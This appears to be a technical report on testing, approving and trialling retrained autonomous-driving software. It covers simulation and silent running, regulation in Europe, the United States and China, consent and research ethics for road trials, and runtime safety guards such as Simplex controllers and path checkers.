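Closed-loop simulation takes time, and a carmaker has to repeat it for each update and each type of vehicle. In *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026) studied how to shorten the work. Their example was a suite of 224 simulated tests of adaptive cruise control and lane keeping on seven vehicles, from a city car to a pickup truck. The scenarios included stretches of real roads, such as the A4 motorway near Bergamo. The suite took 59 hours to run.

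The method orders tests of the updated software by the margin by which the old software passed them, smallest first. The cruise control had to stay at least 20 metres behind the vehicle in front. If the smallest gap in a test was 25 metres, the margin was 5 metres, and that test should run before one with a margin of 30 metres. Engineers can also skip tests when the seven vehicles' margins in a scenario are close enough together. They test only the vehicle with the smallest margin and apply its result to the other six.

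In an experiment on five updates, running the tests in order of margin found the first failure after 3 tests on average, compared with about 5 in random order. A rival method, which looked for sudden jumps in the control signals, needed fewer than 2, but ordering by margin tended to find failures earlier over the whole suite.

Skipping tests was riskier. At its most aggressive setting, it saved 26–30% of the running time but missed 21% of the failures on average, and 68% for one update. That update had shortened the lane-keeping controller's planning from 30 steps ahead to 7, after which the vehicles differed so much that one could no longer represent the rest. For the two cruise-control updates, a cautious setting saved time without missing any failures.

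The software in this study was conventional, and the researchers knew what each update changed because they had made the change themselves, for instance by limiting the brakes to 10% of their force. Nobody can describe the changes in a retrained network this way. Bombarda and colleagues found that old margins predict new failures poorly when an update changes behaviour a lot, and the reversals in ContinualDrive suggest that retraining often causes such large changes. A team updating a driving model can still run the tests with the smallest margins first, to reject a bad version early. But it should run the whole suite before an active trial, since skipping tests saved at most four hours in this study.

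### What a silent log leaves out

Suppose a car is travelling at 90 km/h (25 metres per second) in the right-hand lane, behind a slower lorry. Another car is approaching in the left lane, 30 metres back, at 108 km/h (30 metres per second). The trial software, running without control of the car, outputs a lane change to the left. The production software keeps the car behind the lorry, and the other car goes past.

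To check whether the lane change would have been safe, an analyst can add the planned path to the recording and leave the other car's movements unchanged. That car gains 5 metres every second, so the gap is 10 metres after four seconds and zero after six. Checking only the first four seconds would therefore miss the collision that an eight-second check finds.

Neither result shows what would have happened. The recorded driver had an empty lane ahead and no reason to brake. With a car in front, the driver could have matched its speed and kept a 10-metre gap by braking very gently, at about 0.6 metres per second squared. A driver looking at a phone might not have slowed at all. The recording contains no evidence about either case, because the trial software never moved the car.

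The recording is also a poor guide to what the trial software would have decided next. If the software had been driving, its cameras would have shown the left lane two seconds into the manoeuvre. In the silent trial, it still receives images from behind the lorry and makes a new plan from there. Nobody can tell from the log whether it would have finished the lane change, abandoned it halfway or braked. Even a month of silent running, which may record a million first moves, doesn't show what the software would have done after any of them.

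Silent running also doesn't show how small errors add up. Suppose the trial software would steer the car 10 centimetres too far to the right every second. In silent running, the production software keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so each new plan from the trial software starts from the right place and is only slightly wrong. If the trial software were in control and nothing corrected the drift, the car would be a metre off centre after ten seconds.

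Silent logs are still good evidence about anything that doesn't depend on what happens next. For example, a planned path that runs through a pedestrian already standing in the road is wrong no matter how anyone would have reacted.

Simulation can supply some of the missing reactions, but simulators differ in which parts of the scene respond to the car. *DriveE2E* (2025), which presents a simulator built from real traffic recordings, classifies driving tests by how they treat other road users and the car's own view. The table adds silent running and the active trial to this classification.

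| Test | The trial software's view of the road | Other road users |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded data | From wherever the recorded car drove | Repeat the recording |
| Silent running | From wherever the production software or the driver takes the car | React to the production software or the driver |
| Simulation with replayed traffic | From wherever the trial software drives | Repeat the recording |
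| Simulation with reactive traffic | From wherever the trial software drives | Follow a computer model of drivers |
| Active trial | From wherever the trial software drives | React as real people |

*DriveE2E* notes that the modelled drivers in reactive traffic may behave unrealistically. If they always brake in time, a planner that cuts in too closely will look safe.

### How well recorded data predicts driving

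Several recent studies measure how far open-loop scores can be trusted. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from the supplier Bosch, uses other researchers' published results for planners tested both on recorded data and in closed-loop simulation. It compares how the planners rank on the two tests using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders match, −1 when they are opposite and near 0 when they are unrelated.

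Across seven planners, the error (the distance between planned and recorded paths) had a correlation of −0.36 with the driving score. A perfect predictor would have reached −1, because a smaller error should go with a higher score. With so few planners, −0.36 could easily be chance. The planner with the smallest error had the second-worst driving score.

NAVSIM, a more elaborate open-loop test, did much better. It checks each four-second plan for collisions, leaving the road and progress, among other things. Across eight planners, its overall score had a correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving. The correlation was only 0.45 for its collision check alone, partly because nearly all the planners did well on it, and 0.83 for its measure of progress. A planner called SafeDrive had the best collision result of the eight and came third on NAVSIM overall, but it came only fifth in closed loop,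 which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for slow driving.

That last result also shows a limit of the closed-loop score, which combines safety with getting to the destination. A carmaker deciding whether to risk an active trial may care much more about safety. Similarly, in *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for motorway work zones, two planners had almost the same overall score in closed-loop simulation, but one got further along its routes by driving more aggressively and the other broke fewer rules. Replay could not have revealed this difference, because the vehicle in a replay gets exactly as far as the recorded car did. A release team should therefore look at collisions and rule-breaking separately from progress.

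These comparisons involve planners of different designs. Open-loop error looks somewhat more reliable when a carmaker compares two versions of the same planner. Wang and colleagues cite research by Waymo, a driverless taxi operator, which found a regular relationship between open-loop error and closed-loop failures within a single family of models as data and computing grew. In ContinualDrive, ranking the PlanTF updates by open-loop error gave roughly the same order as ranking them by closed-loop driving, with a correlation of 0.77. But the team can't tell from such a ranking whether the best update beats the version in service, and in ContinualDrive none measurably did. Li and colleagues recommend using open-loop scores to detect a collapse and closed-loop scores to make the decision. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends combining at least one test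 on real logs with one in which the traffic reacts.

Closed-loop simulation also needs checking. Wang and colleagues report that the same model's score can vary by about 5 points out of 100 between runs of the simulator they studied, so a close comparison needs more than one run. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) reports that researchers set a common limit for uncomfortable driving from recordings of expert drivers, then used it in closed-loop simulators without checking whether it still measured comfort there.

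### What silent running adds to simulation

Carmakers have reason to keep the silent stage even if simulation decides whether an updated model may take control. *Governed Capability Evolution*, a study of robot upgrades, reports that 40% of the regressions detected in its sandbox and shadow stages were found only in shadow mode. It also estimates that skipping the shadow stage would have raised unsafe activations from zero under the full procedure to about 6%.

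The system was a simulated robot arm that grasped, aligned and placed objects. The researchers had planted most of the faults, and the "live" input in the shadow stage also came from a simulation. The 40% is therefore not an estimate for cars. The kind of fault is more useful than the percentage. Shadow mode caught unstable retrying that appeared only under live timing. A driving model could have a similar fault that appears only when, for example, camera images arrive late or out of order, and a simulator that delivers every image on time would not expose it.

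### Approving the release

Someone then has to weigh the results of simulations, silent logs and test drives, which may conflict. Waymo has published the most detailed account of how a company does this. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) treats the decision as an assessment of residual risk, the risk that remains in a new deployment after all the testing and precautions. Waymo applies its method to major software upgrades as well as to new areas and new vehicles, according to Future Transport News' *Waymo details criteria for safe deployment of autonomous vehicles*.

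Waymo's method uses twelve criteria, which together should establish that the system meets its requirements and performs well in the places where it will operate (Waymo, 2025). They also cover known risks and the monitoring that should catch new ones. In CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025), the company says it uses so many criteria because no single metric or method can evaluate the safety of an automated vehicle, so it combines measurements with qualitative evidence.

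The evidence comes from testing in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads, as Waymo described in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). By then its system had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads, mostly with a trained operator who could take over. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how, after approval, the company kept checking whether the vehicles met the metrics on which it had based its approval.

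The team has to use judgement when the results conflict. Suppose a new version halves the number of simulated rear-end collisions but fails three night-time pedestrian scenes that the production software passes, and the test drivers have covered too few kilometres at night to provide useful evidence. No formula determines how many avoided rear-end collisions would justify one of those failures. The team could retrain the model, limit the trial to daylight or reject the version. Limiting the trial makes sense only if the failures depend on darkness, which engineers would have to check by running the same three scenes in simulated daylight.

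Waymo wrote these criteria and applies them to its own vehicles, so publishing them shows how it reasons but doesn't show that its decisions are right. Waymo also acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to build the case for a release. A maker of private cars can't copy the method unchanged because the people in its customers' cars aren't trained operators. But it can use trained test drivers in the first active trial and wait for the results before letting the software control customers' cars.

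For such a carmaker, the evidence supports a strict rule. The new version should match or beat the production software in closed-loop simulation, both overall and in the situations most likely to injure someone, and engineers should examine every scene it fails that the production software passed. It should then run silently on the vehicles' own computers without missing its deadlines or producing dangerous plans. If the results are unclear, the team should keep it running silently while they add simulation scenes or collect more data.

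The table lists the earliest stage that can be expected to reveal each type of failure, and how the failure may still escape.

| Type of failure | Earliest stage that can reveal it | How it may still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Worse detection of people or objects | Replay of recorded data | The recordings lack the situation |
| Dangerous plan in a scene that the old version handled | Replay if the plan is wrong at once, otherwise closed-loop simulation | The average improves and nobody checks single scenes |
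| Small errors that build up | Closed-loop simulation | The simulated drives are too short |
| Excessive caution that blocks traffic | Closed-loop simulation | The score rewards only the absence of collisions |
| Missed deadlines on the car's own computer | Silent running | The trial ends before a heavy load occurs |
| Faults caused by late or irregular sensor data | Silent running | The log omits running times |
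| Wrong first move in a situation that nobody thought to simulate | Silent running in many cars | The car doesn't send that moment to the engineers |
| Manoeuvre that real drivers or pedestrians misread | Active trial | Few such encounters occur during the trial |
| Human driver who pays less attention with the new version | Active trial | Trained test drivers stay alert when customers would not |
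| Very rare crash | Wide release, if at all | The fleet drives too little to show a difference |

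## Getting approval and consent for a trial on public roads

A model that has passed simulation and silent running may still be illegal to switch on. Before trial software affects a car on a public road, the developer must establish whether the system drives or only assists a driver, whose cars will run it, whether an authority must approve the change first, and who must be told about a crash. It must also find out who agrees to take part, and decide what it owes to people who can't be asked for consent.

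Approval and consent requirements differ between Europe, the United States and China, so this section follows one example through all three. Suppose a carmaker has 500,000 cars of one model on the road, all with SAE level 2 driver assistance. It wants to send a retrained driving model to 1% of them, 5,000 cars chosen at random, for two months. The rest would keep the current driving model.

### Europe: approval before release

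In the European Union, an authority must certify that a type of vehicle meets the legal requirements before the carmaker may sell it. *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) governs this procedure, which is called type approval. Many of the technical requirements come from UN regulations, which a number of countries outside the EU also apply. A later update can weaken the basis for the approval, because the cars on the road may no longer behave like the car the authority examined.

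*UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, governs software updates to vehicles and has been in force since January 22, 2021. It requires each manufacturer to have a software update management system, which is a set of audited procedures. The manufacturer must be able to identify the cars that should receive an update, check that it is compatible with their hardware and existing software, and assess before release whether it affects any approved system. The European Union added the regulation to its type-approval rules because an update can affect other approved systems in the same vehicle. In *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, identifies ISO 24089 as the closest standard for the detailed procedures.

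If the update leaves everything in the approval valid, the manufacturer records its reasoning and releases the software. If it changes something in the approval file, the manufacturer has to tell the authority, which may amend the file, extend the approval (often after more tests) or require a new one. A new function that changes lanes without a command from the driver clearly needs an extension, while a corrected spelling on the display clearly doesn't.

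A retrained network is harder to classify. It may have the same functions, sensors and speed limits as before, so the approval file may need no changes. Yet the car may take every bend differently, and no list of changes can show that the approved behaviours are unaffected. The safest course is to repeat the approval tests with the new model and show the authority the results.

Regulation 156 also uses an identification number, the RXSWIN, for the software behind each approved system. According to a 2026 working document described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, cars already on the road need an RXSWIN for every UN approval that the manufacturer assesses during an update, unless it plans no updates for that system. The number must change if the update leads to a new or extended approval. If it changes, an inspector could read it to tell the 5,000 trial cars from the rest.

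Regulation 156 doesn't require a carmaker to run the same software version in every car of a type, so a trial of different versions is allowed in Europe if an approval covers each one. Small trials aren't exempt, so 5,000 cars need the same approval as 500,000. The EU regulation does treat prototypes separately when a manufacturer uses them on the road for a specific test programme, but only if it designed and built them for that purpose, which rules out customers' cars.

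National law can add another obstacle. Zastrow (2021), in slides from the carmaker Stellantis, pointed out that type-approval law lets an authority extend an approval, while registration law determines whether an already registered car may receive the change. The two were not always consistent, and Zastrow asked governments to harmonize them. Work on this continues. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes changes to thirteen regulations that would let a manufacturer seek separate approvals for the software in registered cars and in new ones. That would help a carmaker support old cars, but it would not specifically help a trial that compares two random groups of cars of the same age.

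In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for systems that drive without supervision, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One is UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that use type approval, and the other is a Global Technical Regulation that other countries can build into their own law. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the Global Technical Regulation requires a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitoring after release. The manufacturer must also write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the vehicle can safely do all the driving. A trial that puts a different driving model in 1% of driverless cars would need a safety case that covers that model.

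Regulation 185 was not yet in force in late 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent governments the formal notification on July 30, and they have six months from then to object, so the regulation will probably take effect in early 2027. Connected Automated Driving, in *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, had expected it to take effect about a month after the vote.

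### The United States: release first, answer for it later

American law has no approval stage for ordinary cars. The manufacturer certifies that each vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks samples and investigates problems afterwards. The standards cover things like brakes, lights and airbags, but none sets a general level of skill for a model that steers and controls speed under a driver's supervision.

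The carmaker in the example may therefore send its retrained level 2 model to 5,000 customers without federal approval. It must not disable equipment that a standard requires, and it remains responsible for any safety defect. The carmaker has less to do before the trial than it would in Europe, but it may face a heavier burden afterward because it can't show that an authority examined the software.

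The states regulate automated driving on their roads, and their rules differ. California requires permits for systems at level 3 and above but not for level 2. It has separate permits for testing with a human driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. A test driver must work on the manufacturer's behalf and have suitable training. A carmaker therefore can't use a test permit to try a level 3 model with ordinary customers. It needs a deployment permit, so it must treat the trial version as a product ready for the public.

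The new UN texts won't change this soon. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the Global Technical Regulation relies on safety cases rather than a single performance figure that every vehicle must reach. The United States endorsed the rules, but American authorities would have to turn them into domestic law before a carmaker had to follow them.

### China: tested software only

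China had few obstacles to such trials until 2025. On February 25 of that year, the industry ministry and the market regulator issued a joint notice on over-the-air updates. *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*, by the law firm CMS, describes the notice's four classes of update.

| Update | What the carmaker must do |
|---|---|
| Leaves the car's main technical parameters unchanged | File it with both regulators before release |
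| Changes those parameters | Obtain a product change permit, then file |
| Concerns autonomous driving functions | Obtain a permit under the rules for admitting vehicles to the market |
| Removes a defect | Follow the recall rules and stop making and selling the defective cars |

The notice also expanded the list of technical parameters to cover driver assistance, including how the car perceives its surroundings and interacts with the driver. Retraining might not change any of these parameters, so under this notice alone, the carmaker in the example could start the trial after a filing, as long as the software met the technical standards and the carmaker had tested it sufficiently. Each of the 5,000 owners would first have to confirm the update, after being told its purpose and what would change.

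Then, on March 29, 2025, three people died when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete pole at 97 km/h, seconds after the driver had taken over from the assistance system. On April 16, the ministry called in nearly 60 representatives of carmakers. According to a transcript seen by Reuters (Insurance Journal, 2025), carmakers could no longer use remote updates to test and improve driver assistance on delivered cars without approval.

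The European Transport Safety Council's *China bans public beta testing of automated driving systems* (2025) relied on media reports of that meeting. The ministry's published summary, relayed in SMM's *MIIT* (2025), is milder and covers full testing, clear limits for each system, honest advertising and the duty to inform users. The evidence for the best-known Chinese restriction is therefore a transcript, and even that describes a ban on unapproved trials rather than on all trials.

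In August 2025, China's market regulator published draft rules that would bar carmakers from releasing an update without filing it, sending users versions they had not thoroughly tested, or using updates to hide defects (Ge, 2025, *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control*). The consultation closed that September, and Digital Policy Alert's *Notice on strengthening recall, production consistency supervision, and standardised publicity* (2025) lists no final text.

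Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reported in July 2026 that the regulators had finished a mandatory standard for driver assistance, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to new models submitted for approval, according to Gasgoo's *Mandatory NOA Standards Loom* (2026). A system must record driving data and lock the driver out for at least 30 minutes after repeated misuse. The most advanced class, which follows a navigation route, may not change lanes across a solid line and must hand back control before intersections. A trial model in this class that drove through intersections itself would break the standard, even if it performed better there. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory safety standard* reported that a separate standard for levels 3 and 4 takes effect on July 1, 2027.

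In China, a yearlong inspection campaign that began on August 27, 2026 forbids carmakers to change technical parameters over the air once inspectors have sealed the test samples. The rule is meant to stop carmakers from getting one configuration approved and delivering another, but its effect on cars sold years ago is less clear. The Next Web's *A rethink for China's carmakers as regulators tell them to fix quality* (2026) contrasts this rule with Europe's approach, which lets a manufacturer make such a change if it assesses the effect on the approval.

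The second step, a draft of October 10, would require tests of driver-assistance and autonomous-driving software in real vehicles, in routine and extreme conditions, according to Gasgoo's *China to Tighten Vehicle Approval Rules* (2026). Carmakers could no longer simply accept a supplier's test report. Yicai Global's *China Drafts Tighter Innovative Design, R&D Testing Rules for Cars* reported that from 2027 they would also have to submit 51 extra technical parameters with each new model.

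In China, then, a carmaker can probably send the new model to 1% of its cars once it has finished testing, filed the update and obtained whatever approval the regulators require. It is not allowed to use those cars to find out whether the model is ready. What the notice calls sandbox supervision may offer an official route for something closer to an experiment. Once a product has its permit, the carmaker gives the market regulator a plan for in-depth testing and a risk assessment, and the regulator guides the tests. About 15 million cars in China had route-following assistance by August 2026, so even 1% of them is about 150,000 cars.

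### Crashes and defects during a trial

All three regimes give the carmaker duties once something goes wrong. The table shows the main ones for the level 2 case.

| | A trial car crashes | The carmaker finds a safety defect |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Inform the authorities at once if the car presents a serious risk | Correct it immediately |
| United States | Report within five days if the system was active shortly before the crash and, for example, someone died or an airbag opened (federal order as amended in June 2025) | Notify NHTSA within five working days and repair the cars free of charge |
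| China | Report within 24 hours after a death or injury, otherwise within 48 hours | Follow the recall rules, even if an over-the-air update can fix it |

China also requires quarterly reports on less serious events, such as the system switching itself off after a fault, and on the total distance driven with assistance active. A carmaker running a trial should keep these figures separately for each software version anyway.

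The duties on defects can apply to the control group as well. Suppose that after a month the comparison shows that the current version brakes dangerously late for cyclists, while the trial version brakes promptly. The carmaker now knows of a defect in 495,000 cars and can't leave them as they are for another month to complete the comparison. The trial plan should name a person who can end the comparison for this reason, and it should not be the person who wants the comparison's result.

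### What the Volvo drivers agreed to

Permission from an authority doesn't mean the people in the car have agreed to an experiment. The Volvo trials are the best-documented example of how drivers gave consent. *Bayesian propensity score matching in automotive embedded software engineering* (Liu, Mattos and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial of new energy-management software on 38 hybrid cars that the company leased to its employees. The drivers had signed agreements to take part in such tests. They knew their cars had new software, but the researchers did not tell them the details.

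Not telling the drivers was reasonable for software that shifts work between a battery and an engine. They had no controls to operate differently, and someone who knows that a car should use less fuel may start to drive more gently, which would spoil the comparison. Not telling them would be dangerous with a model that steers, because a supervising driver has to catch its faults and so needs to know that the car may now brake later or pass closer to parked cars.

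Liu and colleagues list lack of consent to the scope of the software as one reason an experiment may be unethical. Signed agreements from employees only partly address this concern. Someone who leases a car from an employer may hesitate to refuse the employer's request, even if nobody applies pressure. In a related trial, *Size matters?*, employees drove the 28 cars as their main family cars, so passengers could include a spouse or child who had not signed an agreement.

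An owner who taps "install now" accepts an update, but may not know that the company picked the car at random, left most others unchanged and will compare how often the two groups crash. To get consent to the trial itself, a carmaker has to ask for it separately, before it assigns cars to groups, and then randomize only among the owners who agree. This makes the sample less typical but keeps the comparison between the two groups fair.

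The carmaker could then give both groups the same warning that the car may have a new driving model and that the driver should watch it as closely as on the first day. In Europe and China, the carmaker can't completely hide who has which version, because it must tell owners what an update changes. Sending the control group a dummy update with invented notes would mislead people whose consent the carmaker had asked for.

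It also needs to be clear who is responsible for an accident during the trial. China's new standard holds the driver responsible at all times, according to Gasgoo, so an owner could be blamed for a mistake made by a software version assigned to the car at random. In May 2026, BYD promised to cover accidents for one year when owners use its city-navigation system properly. A company running a trial could make a similar promise to its participants and to anyone their cars injure.

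### Are the people on the road research subjects?

Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers haven't agreed to the trial, and the company can't get their consent with a form. One view is that a road trial is therefore research on human subjects without their consent. The US rules for federally funded research define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. An active trial closely resembles this, because the company intervenes in traffic according to a plan and assigns the risk at random to learn a result it doesn't yet know. In a drug trial, an independent board would have to approve the plan and patients could withdraw at any time, but a cyclist can't withdraw from a road trial that hasn't been announced.

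This argument is legally weaker than it sounds. The American research rules mostly don't bind a private company that pays for its own tests, and a company checking its own product may not be seeking generalizable knowledge. A pedestrian the car passes may not count as a research subject unless the researchers collect information about that person. But the rules exist because people should not bear risks for someone else's benefit without a say or at least an independent check, and that reason applies no matter who pays for the tests.

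The usual reply is that every software release exposes the public to risk anyway. Suppose the cars in the example each cover 1,000 km a month and cause one injury crash per million kilometres, and the new model raises this rate by 20% without the carmaker knowing. If the carmaker sends the model to all 500,000 cars, they will cause about 200 extra injury crashes in two months. If it sends the model to only 5,000 cars, they will cause about two, so it would be odd to require an ethics board only for the smaller release.

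The reply is sound only if the carmaker would otherwise have released the model to everyone. Liu and colleagues could say that their software variants went through the same release process as any other, so the trial lowered the risk compared with a normal release. If the company would consider the model too risky to release without the trial, the real alternative is more simulation and more driving by trained staff, which would cause no extra crashes among customers. In that case the two injuries count as harm caused by the research, and bystanders have a fair complaint.

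To decide how much review a trial needs, the release team should state in writing, before the trial starts, whether it would send this version to the whole fleet today if trials were impossible. If it would, the trial is a cautious first step of a release, and the company's normal safety review, the required approvals and honest update notes are probably enough. If it would not, the company should start with its own test drivers and have outsiders review the plan, including its limits on harm and the conditions for stopping.

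Research in emergency medicine is a closer precedent for bystanders than an ordinary drug trial. American rules allow some research on patients who are too ill to consent, but the researchers must first consult the communities where it will take place and publish the plan and its risks. They must also have an independent committee monitor the data, and publish the results. A carmaker could do much the same by announcing the towns, the months, the number of cars and what the new model does differently, and giving a telephone number for complaints. Some people who know about the trial may behave differently near the cars or test them on purpose. Naming the area without marking the individual cars would limit this.

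## Limiting what the trial software can do

Pedestrians can't opt out of an active trial, so their safety depends on how far the trial software can change what the car does. Under the tightest limit, engineers can adjust only a few numbers inside software that has already passed its tests. A new driving model can't be tested under that limit, because it has to steer and brake. It needs runtime guards, on-board mechanisms that block or replace unsafe output while the vehicle is moving. It usually also needs limits on where it may drive or a person who can take over.

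### Changing a few numbers from the cloud

The energy-management trial that Liu and colleagues described in 2021 used the tightest kind of limit. They call the carmaker "company A", but two of the four researchers worked at Volvo Cars. Named parameters determined how the function behaved, and the software had two sets of them. The local set held the default values, and the cloud set had blank slots that a server could fill.

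Every car received this software through the normal release process, but it changed nothing until the engineers enrolled a car in the trial. The system then worked as follows:

1. When the driver switched on the car, it sent the server its vehicle identification number, which is unique to each car.
2. The server looked for the number in its list of trial cars. If the number wasn't there, the server sent no reply and the car used its local values.
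3. If the car was in the control group, it also used its local values. If it was in the treatment group, it received the cloud values.
4. During the drive, the car stored measurements briefly and uploaded them at intervals.
5. When the connection to the server ended, the car returned to its local values automatically.

Suppose one parameter sets the battery charge at which a hybrid car starts its engine. The local value is 20%, and the engineers want to try 25%. They enter the new value on the server and the treatment cars use it, but a car that loses its connection goes back to 20%.

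The trial covered 50 company cars over 18 months and measured 58 quantities. Together the cars travelled more than 18,000 km a week, or about 360 km each, and drivers used over 80% of them daily. At that rate the fleet would have covered about 1.4 million km over the trial. The trial produced 1.7 gigabytes of data a week. The self-driving laboratory vehicles of Giaimo and Berger could produce that much in about six seconds.

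The cloud slots let the engineers try new values without the usual wait of three to twelve months. They needed a full update only to add a parameter. Drivers could disconnect their cars from the cloud by hand, and the engineers monitored how often they did. If drivers disconnect treatment cars more often than control cars, they may dislike the new setting.

Since the car accepts values only for parameters it already has, a mistake on the server can't give it a new function. Someone could still enter 250 instead of 25, so the car should also check that each value is within a tested range.

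### Why a driving model doesn't fit

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits fine-tuning but not new concepts. In the hybrid example, engineers can change when the engine starts, but they can't make the car plan its charging around the weather forecast, because no parameter exists for that. Parameters can also affect each other, so a team testing battery heating has to coordinate its trials with a team measuring energy use.

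Functions that must respond within milliseconds can't wait for a server. Liu and colleagues suggest installing both variants of these functions in the car and using the cloud only to switch between them. The already tested variant is then always available as a fallback, but engineers can no longer adjust the new one without another software update.

A neural network has too many parameters for the original method. PlanTF, the smaller of the two planners in the ContinualDrive tests, has about 2 million weights. A server could send that many values, but nobody could give a safe range for each weight, because a weight's effect depends on all the others. A network with a different structure would also need different slots.

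The carmaker therefore has to install the whole new model next to the old one and use the cloud switch to select which one drives. The switch still determines which cars take part and can return them to the old model, but it doesn't limit what the new model does while driving. Other guards have to do that, and the table lists them roughly from tightest to loosest.

| Guard | What goes in | What triggers it | What happens next |
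|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler controller | The car's position and speed, and the distance to obstacles | The car is about to leave the conditions from which the simpler controller can recover | The simpler controller takes over, usually to slow down or stop |
| Path checker | The planned path, detected objects and the edges of the road | The path risks a collision, leaves the road or rules out a safe stop | The car uses another path or its fallback |
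| Distance rule | The car's speed, and the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead | The gap is shorter than a formula allows | The car brakes |
| Restricted roads and speeds | The car's place on the map, its speed, the weather and the time | The car would leave the permitted conditions | The car slows, changes its route or hands over control |
| Safety driver | What the person sees and feels | The person's judgement | The person steers or brakes |

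### Handing over to a simpler controller

Engineers developed the Simplex architecture to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update controllers while the machine is running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025). The architecture combines an advanced controller that nobody has proved safe, here the trial software, with a simple controller that engineers can verify. A monitor selects which one controls the machine.

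The simple controller only has to keep the machine safe or make it safe again. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasizes that it doesn't have to match the advanced controller's abilities. In a car, for example, it might only apply the brakes.

The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. Engineers therefore calculate a region of attraction, the set of conditions from which the simple controller is certain to recover. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that a cautious calculation restricts the advanced controller. For example, if engineers can prove recovery only up to 60 km/h, the monitor has to intervene there even if the brakes could cope with 80 km/h. Jäger and colleagues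 use several simple controllers and choose among them according to the situation. In tests on a mobile robot design, their method maintained safety when they introduced faults.

Nesti and colleagues tested the Simplex design on a small rover that a neural network drove along a laboratory corridor about 20 metres long. The monitor and the simple controller ran in a separate part of the rover's computer, without internet access, and used only a laser scanner (lidar) to measure distances. Every 100 ms, the monitor checked how close the rover was to walls and obstacles. It limited the speed to 1.5 metres per second in the outermost of three zones and to 1 metre per second in the next. In the innermost zone it stopped the rover, and a person had to confirm before the network could drive again. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within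 100 ms.

The researchers kept the side zones small, because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor only two metres wide. Cars on narrow streets face the same trade-off, but at much higher speeds. At its top speed of 3 metres per second, the rover moves 30 centimetres between measurements, while a car at 72 km/h moves 2 metres in the same time.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, measured the effects of unnecessary braking. In a driving simulator, they made a neural network behave as if it had missed a stationary obstacle. Their guard used lidar and a conventional algorithm to detect the obstacle separately. They ran each version ten times in each situation.

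| | Network alone | With basic guard | With guard that also used lane positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a collision, obstacle in the car's lane | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Routes completed, obstacle near the car's lane | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The basic guard braked for obstacles that the car would have passed safely. Using the network's own lane detection reduced this problem but made the guard rely partly on the software it was checking. Bansal and colleagues prove that this reliance is acceptable only if the lane detection is independent of the obstacle detection. If both fail together, the guard may classify a dangerous obstacle as harmless.

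The proof also covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away from the car, so it doesn't cover a cyclist crossing the road. The simulations had no other traffic.

Carmakers have begun to sell cars with a similar design. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani describes how the Mercedes-Benz CLA combines an AI driving system with a parallel safety system built by conventional methods. The article, written for NVIDIA, the chipmaker that supplies the software, gives no figures on how often the safety system intervenes, so outsiders can't tell how much the car's safety depends on it.

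### Choosing the fallback

The hybrid's engine setting can go back to 20% at any moment. But a driving model may fail halfway through a lane change, so the fallback must be able to continue from there.

The production software is the best fallback when there is time to use it, because it can complete the journey. It has to run in the background with current sensor data while the trial model drives, since a model that takes two seconds to start is too slow to take over at motorway speed. Both models need computing time, so the supervisor has to protect the production model's share.

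When a collision is seconds away, braking is more reliable than using another large network to generate a new plan. But stopping in the lane can cause a rear-end crash, particularly on a motorway, so the car should brake only as hard as necessary and then let the production software find a safe place to stop.

The control system also needs a rule for going back to the trial software. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a machine unstable. A car near the limit might brake, return to the trial software, speed up and brake again. For a first trial, the simplest rule is to keep the production software driving for the rest of the journey and have engineers review the recording before the trial software drives that car again. Rolling back the software on every car requires evidence from the fleet.

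### Checking the path before the car follows it

A path checker examines each plan before the car carries it out. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), existing methods check plans for collisions and compare them with the space other road users could reach and the edges of the road. They also check whether a fallback would still be possible, which can rule out a plan that is safe in itself. For example, a path between two lorries might avoid both but leave the car nowhere to go if one moved sideways.

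Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate" (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate AI-based system in the company's driverless taxis that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that violates them or risks a collision.

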